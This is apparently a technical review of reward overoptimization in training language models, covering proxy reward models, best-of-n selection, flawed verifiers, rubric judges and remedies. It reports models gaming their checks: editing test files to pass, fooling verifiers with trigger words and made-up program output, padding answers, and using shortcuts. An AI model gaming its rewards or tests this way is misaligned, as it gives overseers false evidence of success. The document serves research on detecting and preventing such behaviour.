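Another option is to collect new human judgements during training and update the reward model. Suppose a developer does this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a total gain of:

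d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, one round gives a gain of about 0.8 and four rounds give 6.3. Gao and colleagues didn't test this formula, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. But it gives a reason to expect that a proxy that developers keep correcting can withstand much more optimization than a fixed one.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

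Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/penalty weight) and rescales the results to sum to 1. One can therefore infer the reward that a policy is implicitly maximizing from how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relationship to train the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones than they were in the original model.

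*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved further from the original. Models with a loose KL limit did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

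The smallest model's win rate started to fall almost immediately. The largest model's win rate fell less, and with IPO it hardly fell at all. Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't show that the logarithmic formula is better.

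The decline occurs even though these methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues explain it with a case of three possible answers, A, B and C. In the data, A is preferred to B once and B to A once, and C is never judged. The training objective requires only that A and B be equally likely, so a policy that chooses each half the time does as well as one that nearly always chooses C and splits the rest evenly between A and B. With real language, the data cover a tiny share of the possible answers, and training can move probability to answers outside the data.

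The smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so length can't be the only feature that training exaggerates.

### How much optimization the data can support

These experiments leave a practical question about how far a developer should optimize with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a general answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

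√(min{log M, K})

The proof of this uses a simplified model in which every possible answer has a true value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the starting policy selects answers without regard to their value.

The KL budget puts one upper limit on the gain. A standard inequality limits how much a policy can raise the average of any quantity by moving K nats away from the starting policy. Here it implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

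The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the expected value of any other answer is only average. At best, the policy picks the best of the relevant answers in the data, of which there are at most about 2pM. The best of N independent normal values is typically no more than σ√(2 log N) above average, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

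A developer can come close to both ceilings. With M comparisons, the developer can compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers and so rank the whole set. The policy can then draw as many relevant answers from the set as its KL budget allows and choose the highest-ranked one. For large budgets, this achieves at least about 71% of the maximum.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps very little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ. The KL budget worth using rises from about 7.6 to 14.5 nats. Doubling the maximum gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 would need about a trillion.

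This theory explains the leveling off of gains better than their decline. In the proof, the proxy assigns each answer its expected value given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy further never lowers the average true value, because the proxy correctly rates unfamiliar answers as average. The decline in real experiments comes from proxies that rate some unfamiliar answers too highly.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a language model with 4 billion parameters write 600 answers to each. The gold model compared these answers in 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained each proxy on between 600 and all 300,000 comparisons. They then had each proxy pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts,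 varied the number of answers, and recorded the highest average gold score its picks reached.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results were similar for the larger proxies and for a method that favours high-scoring answers without always choosing the top one. When the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels, the law still explained at least about 95% of the variation.

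The experiment clearly shows that returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. It gives less support to the law's exact form, because plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with accurate labels, the square root did significantly better. The researchers searched for the best number of samples in every case, so they didn't test the part of the law that concerns the KL budget.

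Datasets with more comparisons always had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve. The proof also assumes that the values of different answers are independent, whereas a real reward model can learn from one poor answer that similar answers are poor. It's somewhat surprising that the law still fits so well.

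### When more samples help and when they hurt

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true reward can change as best-of-n optimization increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They compare a response that wins because the learned reward overrates it to the winner of an auction, who tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

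Their theorem states that the average true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. This is too general. Suppose an answer is good if the proxy ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. A single sample is good 40% of the time, best-of-3 61%, best-of-100 only 10%, and best-of-10,000 almost always, so the average changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is plausible for many proxies but needs checking.

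Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to decide when to stop. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Increasing n slightly makes roughly the top 1/n of answers, as ranked by the proxy, more likely and all the others less likely. HedgeTune finds the n at which the first group's average true score is no better than the second's. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 the proxy has no influence, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

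In one test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy perfect except among its top answers, where they reversed its scoring. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved a 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. With 50 samples, there is a 92% chance that at least one comes from that top 5%, so the error affects nearly every selection even though it barely changes the proxy's overall accuracy.

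They also trained small proxies on comparisons from a gold reward model, with a quarter of the pairs mislabelled in some runs. When the hump appeared, tuning let them reach the top without going past it. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model from the start, and for those it was best not to select at all. The drawback is that tuning requires true scores. The developer can get these from a slow but reliable judge, such as an expert or a more expensive model, but not when nobody can recognize a better answer.

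*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains how best-of-n accuracy changes with the number of samples when each answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, this depends mostly on whether right or wrong answers score higher on average, but with many samples it depends on which group produces more extreme scores.

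Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed. The highest of m scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 log m), so the group with the wider spread eventually wins, even if its mean is lower. Accuracy rises and then falls when right answers have a higher mean but wrong answers have a wider spread. The wrong answers catch up at about:

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

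Suppose the proxy scores right answers 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one after about 270,000 samples. At 1.3 it takes about 260 samples, and at 1.5 only about seven. A small change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can therefore determine whether a developer ever notices the problem.

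This refines the earlier results on heavy-tailed errors. Best-of-n keeps improving as long as right answers dominate among those with very high scores, so high scores aren't a danger in themselves. But even then, it improves more slowly than with a perfect checker. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of failure with a perfect checker falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−np). With an imperfect reward model and normally distributed scores, it falls only as a power of n.

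Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, a combination that leads to a hump.

Their remedy doesn't require anyone to know which answers are right. As samples arrive, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. If the other has a wider spread, the program stops sampling once the formula predicts that more samples will lower accuracy, but it always draws at least 32. For a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, this gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-n on the affected data, with far fewer samples. It didn't help where accuracy was still rising with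 more samples. If wrong answers score higher on average, as they might when they are more persuasive, the program mixes up the two groups and its predictions become unreliable.

### Robots choosing among simulated actions

A reward model can be wrong about the physical world as well as about text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot controlled by a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, the network proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each, and a score weights safety and progress on the task equally. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence.

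The researchers could make the predictions exact or introduce errors. They misplaced objects in the predictions by a typical distance of 10 centimetres along each axis, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They tested 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten attempts at each level, and counted how often the robot finished without breaking a safety rule:

| Setting | Candidates per decision | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
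|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All tasks, imperfect verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Tasks near people, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda can, misplaced objects | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Overall, selection with imperfect verifiers was better than no selection. It kept about half of the improvement in safe completion but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations. Verifier errors therefore hurt safety more than task completion. In the banana task, an extreme case, the robot always placed the banana but broke a safety rule twice as often when it had more options.

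Khattar and colleagues chose the last three rows after seeing the results, so these rows show what can happen but not how often. The soda and banana figures also come from only ten attempts each. When they repeated the tests near people with 18 attempts per task, safe completion again fell, from 77% to 64%. But in those tests the predicted score also fell as the number of candidates grew, so the decline is not a clear case of a proxy rising while true performance falls.

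The records of individual decisions show more directly why safety fell. As the robot considered more candidates, it more often chose unsafe actions that the verifier had predicted to be safe. The number of these choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 16 to 42 when the arm was too strong. Rejecting every action that the verifier predicted to be unsafe would not have prevented any of them.

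Soft selection helped with errors in the arm's response but made little difference with misplaced objects. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. Both results are above the 49.8% that the perfect verifier achieved with ordinary best-of-n. This may be chance, but a plausible reason is that the perfect verifier predicts only the next five steps, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the whole task safely.

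The researchers also adjusted the weights on safety and progress to suit each type of error. This restored steady improvement for the tasks near people. On the other tasks, it helped only slightly when the arm was too strong and worsened both measures when the arm was too weak.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If proxies fail mainly on unfamiliar answers, a developer can lower the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar. Researchers call this pessimism because it treats uncertainty about an answer as a reason to expect less from it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adds a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it has seen, so the method uses the size of its error as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward.

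They tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The small network had trained only on answers to school mathematics questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512:

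| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics, and the combined method reached a higher peak than the reward model alone. On the harder tests, selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model, worked best. This method chooses the most typical answer, which resembles the low-temperature sampling that let chess networks outplay their teachers. Using the reward model on those tests did more harm than good, so the result doesn't show that a developer can safely optimize a bad proxy by adding caution.

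Some of the improvement may also come from the format of the answers. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a high score to a long answer that was wrong and didn't end in the required form. They think the penalty lowered its score mainly because of the incorrect ending format. A method that favours correctly formatted answers will score better on an automatic test even if the reasoning is no better.

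Pessimism also makes it harder to exceed human performance, because brilliant answers are unfamiliar too, and the penalty can't distinguish them from strange bad ones. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which limits how far the selected answers can drift from typical ones, has strong guarantees against decline. But Yu and colleagues report that it has difficulty beating ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen number of samples, because it treats all unfamiliar answers alike. They designed their own penalty to be more selective, but tested it only on questions with known answers.

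### Judges that are stronger than the policy

None of these experiments starts with a policy at human level and measures what happens as optimization takes it further. Rafailov and colleagues come closest, because they compare summaries with human-written ones. But they used GPT-4 to judge which is better and didn't study what happens as a model passes the human writers. The robot safely completes fewer than half of its tasks before any selection, and most of the language models are small.

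The gold-model experiments also make the judge stronger than the system it judges. Gao and colleagues' gold model has five times as many parameters as their main language model, and Aouad and colleagues' has more than 17 times as many. When a system surpasses people, its human judges are weaker than it is. Their mistakes may then be consistent, unlike the randomly reversed labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, because people who can't follow an argument may consistently prefer the more convincing of two wrong ones. More comparisons would average out random mistakes, but the reward model would learn to reproduce consistent ones more accurately.

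## Training against programs and model judges

A program that compares an answer with a known solution, or runs code against tests, doesn't have to predict what people will like, as a reward model does. It can still be overoptimized, though, because it makes mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, documents these mistakes. Programs that mark mathematics hardly ever accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7–14% of right ones on average, for example because the model wrote 0.5 instead of 1/2. Tests of computer code tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Language models used as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and some approve an answer that consists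 of a single colon.

### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

A model can still learn from a verifier that makes random mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 76% without errors. Other models tolerate fewer errors, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

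Verifier mistakes that depend on how the model writes its answer are different, because the model can learn to avoid or trigger them. If a verifier rejects right answers in a certain format, training pushes the model towards other formats, and the mistake gradually stops mattering. If it accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, training pushes the model towards using that phrase. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time when it works on a question, but there is a phrase that always gets an answer accepted. At first, the model writes the phrase instead of working on the question in one answer out of 1,000, so checking the verifier on the model's answers before training would find almost nothing wrong. But if each round of training multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(average reward), the odds of using the phrase roughly double every round, and after ten rounds the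 model uses it about half the time. The model could also get better at answering the questions, but that takes different skills for different questions, while the same phrase works on all of them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the exact verifier, their two models improved from about 20% to 90%. When the verifier rejected every right answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words. Both still learned the arithmetic, but later. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, the result depended on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy stalled at 64% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 86% for the exact verifier. A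 model can write "Certainly" and then do the sum properly. To include "python", the model wrote a program that it couldn't run and made up the output, so the reward reinforced a method that gives wrong answers.

The number of errors at the start didn't predict the damage. Accepting answers within a margin on either side of the right one stalled progress. Accepting them on only one side let through fewer wrong answers but produced worse results, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

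Models don't exploit every wrong acceptance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests inflated the reward during training but left accuracy on new programming problems unchanged. In one experiment on school mathematics, random wrong rejections were worse than random wrong acceptances. Wrong acceptances are especially dangerous when a model can learn to produce them, so it makes sense to look for them before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by attacking verifiers directly to find flaws, such as a code checker that treats printed output as proof that a program works. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests trusting a verifier's rejections but treating the answers it accepts as unproven.

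### An exact reward and seven flawed versions

To measure how much harm a flawed verifier does, researchers need to know the true reward for every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they can know this. A list of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which smallest sets of features determine each decision. A language model must explain decisions by citing the features responsible.

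The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If three features determine a decision and the model cites those three and five others, its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and the reward is about 0.55.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against seven flawed versions of it, one of them at three levels of noise. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. The table gives averages where there were two runs, and the cost is the difference from the exact reward:

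| Verifier | Flaw | Its own final score | True final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.91 | 0.871 | – |
| Sufficiency | Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 0.99 | 0.653 | 0.218 |
| Recall only | Has no penalty for unnecessary features | 1.00 | 0.692 | 0.179 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.157 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.81 | 0.821 | 0.050 |
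| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% | 0.43 | 0.663 | 0.208 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% | 0.46 | 0.641 | 0.230 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.97 | 0.825 | 0.046 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.013 |
| Model judge | Uses a language model to read the explanation | 1.00 | 0.865 | 0.006 |

With the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features and ended up worse than it started. With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every answer soon got full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps the model had no differences in score to learn from.

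A verifier's own score is a poor guide to how much damage it does. The outcome-only verifier and the model judge both finished at 1.00, but one caused a loss of 0.157 and the other almost none. The verifier with outdated rules gave scores that were much too low but did hardly any harm, because this kind of training compares several answers to the same question. The scores can all be wrong as long as they usually rank the answers correctly.

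Results from the noisy verifiers show that generous errors aren't always the most damaging. Misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations when there are ten features. To compare verifiers fairly, Arunkumar and colleagues adjusted for how often each one preferred the worse of two explanations and how many training steps gave any signal. After this adjustment, verifiers that overrated explanations on average did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

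The sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten further runs, but the damage was smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none worked. The task is also narrow, so the figures in the table are better for comparing kinds of error than for predicting the damage elsewhere.

### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Most developers can see how often the verifier accepts an answer but not how often it should have. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the two come apart. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those are wrong, then the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Correctness falls at any moment when:

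p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers make up a larger share of what the verifier accepts. The right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers overall. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all answers, and a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong. If acceptance rises by one percentage point and the wrong share stays the same, correct answers rise by 0.8 points. But if the wrong share also rises by two points, that removes a full point, so the model gives fewer correct answers while its reward improves.

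Wrong answers that pass the check get the same reward as right ones, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. Whether their share grows also depends on what they have in common with right answers. Suppose right answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, so training favours length. Wrong answers that pass will benefit most if they are even longer, but if they are short, this works against them and their share may shrink.

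Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't show whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. The same verifier could accept only right answers in one world and some wrong ones in another, while giving the model the same rewards in both. The prompts, answers, verdicts and updates would then have the same statistics, so no monitor that relies on them could distinguish the two worlds. No adjustment based only on this record can be guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted answers without also reducing right ones. This applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the verifier.

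The proof implies that monitoring needs information about correctness that the verifier doesn't have. A person who reads the answers often has such information, so the proof doesn't rule out monitoring in general. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. In their test on a language model, acceptance rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend.

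### Judges that mark against a list

No program can grade medical advice, so developers often give a language model a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) and ask it which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three frontier models checked the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and the stronger judge on 92%.

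With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met at each checkpoint, from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, such as naming a drug but not the dose.

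A separate medical test, HealthBench, showed the same difference. The model trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained against the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

The strong judge's success holds up only when answers are graded with the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained medical model to the untrained version on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving things out, so the model learned to write long answers full of claims.

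HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards including things. The steady improvement on HealthBench may partly reflect the same flaw. A better judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't penalize faults the rubric doesn't mention. The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain because the panel consists of language models and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

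Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes little compute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's scores closely and peaked within 100 steps of them, while the weak judge's reward didn't indicate when to stop. This fits the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee but not a useful warning sign. The measure is only as good as the rubric, so it wouldn't have warned about the loss of accuracy and conciseness.

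### Right answers by unintended methods

A verifier that marks only the final answer can be right every time and still reward a method the designer didn't want. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for shortcuts such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. GPT-4.1, the least accurate model, had used a shortcut in 44.1% of its answers that were marked correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, at 8.2%. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems and 37.4% of solutions to the hardest set.

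A panel of language models made these judgements. It agreed with human experts on about 75% of a test sample and missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found, so the true shares may be higher.

Some of the shortcuts are good solutions, though. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It calculated that they must be near 200,162 and tested numbers in that range until the product matched. The match proves that the answer is right, because a number has only one factorization into primes. Ren and colleagues still count this as a shortcut because the problem was supposed to test number theory. Checking the product is enough for someone who needs the primes, but it might not suit someone who wants to train a model to reason about numbers.

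The researchers also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. As the instruction became stricter, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. On competition mathematics, where the models were more capable, one version of the instruction raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%.

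### Formal proof and program search

Proof checkers come closest to exact verifiers. The core of Lean, for example, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. A model can't get a false theorem accepted by writing persuasively or by trying a million times, unless Lean has a bug or the model can change what Lean checks. Taking more samples makes high scores from a learned judge less trustworthy, but it doesn't have this effect on accepted proofs.

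Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the question someone meant to ask. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so an ordinary-looking formula can mean something unexpected. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove.

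The risk grows if the model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, because training then rewards translations that are easy to prove. One system translated answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Despite these errors, training that used the system to confirm a model's most common answer worked about as well as training on known answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison.

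People can close most of the gap by checking the formal statement themselves, since it is usually much shorter than the proof. For the 2026 proof of the local smoothing conjecture, they would read the theorem and the definitions it uses instead of the whole proof.

In many practical problems, solutions can be scored but there is no theorem to prove. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version by running it, and builds on the best ones. Researchers who used it have described solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring code. Such flaws are easy to create. For example, a program that checks whether points are equally far apart has to allow for rounding errors, so a search may find points so close together that the program counts all the distances between them as equal.

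Each round of this search starts from the best programs so far, so it can reach exploits that a single round of sampling would almost never find. But the search doesn't change the language models' weights, so finding an exploit on one problem doesn't make the models more likely to use it on the next. People can also read the winning program, correct the scoring code and start again. A model that has learned an exploit through RL is harder to repair, because the exploit is part of its policy.

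### Demonstrations, approval and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to use a better verifier some of the time. When Egashira and colleagues switched to the exact verifier for one step in ten, stalled training mostly recovered. They needed it for every second step to prevent a collapse. The models usually kept writing the words that fooled the flawed verifier, but they learned to combine them with correct reasoning.

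Developers can also retrain a judge on the tricks that fooled it. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses seen in earlier runs, but a new search then found other strings of text that fooled the retrained judge 9–31% of the time. KataGo's developers had the same difficulty when they tried to defend it against new opponents.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine a verifier with demonstrations. They train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers. The model's reward is zero if its answer fails the verifier. If the answer passes, the reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration.

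They tested this on number puzzles in which the model returned its solution and the file of tests, so it could pass by changing the tests. The model trained with ordinary RL cheated in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model trained on the true reward. Another AI model, o4-mini, wrote these demonstrations, and a tenth of them also contained cheating.

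Cheating earns less reward as it becomes more common. If half of the passing answers cheat but only a tenth of the demonstrations do, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer about a 17% chance of being a demonstration, or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5). It gives an honest answer a 64% chance, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5). The results fit this explanation, since cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then almost disappeared.

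The method sacrificed little performance in these tests. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with ordinary RL, and the model made small corrections like a human programmer's instead of rewriting the code. In story writing, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly less than with the judge alone. The main practical difficulties were collecting demonstrations and keeping training stable.

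The drawback could be much more serious for a system meant to surpass its demonstrators. Suppose people would write a certain solution once in a million answers, and the model writes it half the time. An ideal discriminator gives that solution about a two-in-a-million probability of being human-written, so the model gets almost no reward for it, even if it is brilliant. Developers can avoid this by hiding some features from the discriminator. In the number puzzles, the discriminator was given the finished files but not the reasoning, so the model could reason in ways that no demonstrator had. But the discriminator can't penalize cheating in the parts hidden from it.

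*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep agents from learning multi-step plans that exploit a reward. Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. Ordinary RL gives the tests credit when the program passes, so the agent may learn to write weak tests. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it helps with the rest of the task. The agent therefore gains nothing from making the program's job easier with weak tests unless the overseer approves of them. It can still learn to fool the overseer within a single step, but that should be easier to notice than a plan spread over several steps. Christiano's process-based RL relies on the same idea.

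MONA gives up what an agent could learn from long-term results. Suppose an overseer thinks an unusual step lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%, but the step would raise it to 90%. An agent trained with ordinary RL can discover this by trying the step, as AlphaZero did with moves, but MONA trains the agent to avoid it. An agent trained with MONA could still surpass the overseer by finding steps that the overseer would recognize as good but wouldn't have thought of. The loss is greatest on tasks where people can't tell a good step from a bad one until much later, which are also tasks where AlphaZero's kind of learning would add the most.

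### What optimization adds to a flawed verifier

Researchers can separate the effect of optimization from the effect of a bad verifier by keeping the training the same and changing only the verifier. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles that describe several trains and state which ones go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary verifier tests whether the model's answer gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter verifier renames the trains first, so a list of names fails but a rule about the trains' features still passes.

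The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score under the stricter test rose together until about step 250. The stricter score then levelled off while the reward kept rising, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. The same amount of optimization did no visible harm when the verifier checked for the right thing, just as the exact reward improved the model that explained access decisions.

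More optimization can still turn a harmless flaw into a harmful one. OLMo-3 32B, a reasoning model whose training methods are public, never used the shortcut in 1,000 puzzles, but a successor with longer RL training used it 13 times. Extra thinking can have a similar effect. GPT-5 mini used the shortcut in no puzzles at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at the highest. The models that had not gone through verifier-driven RL never used it, although Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

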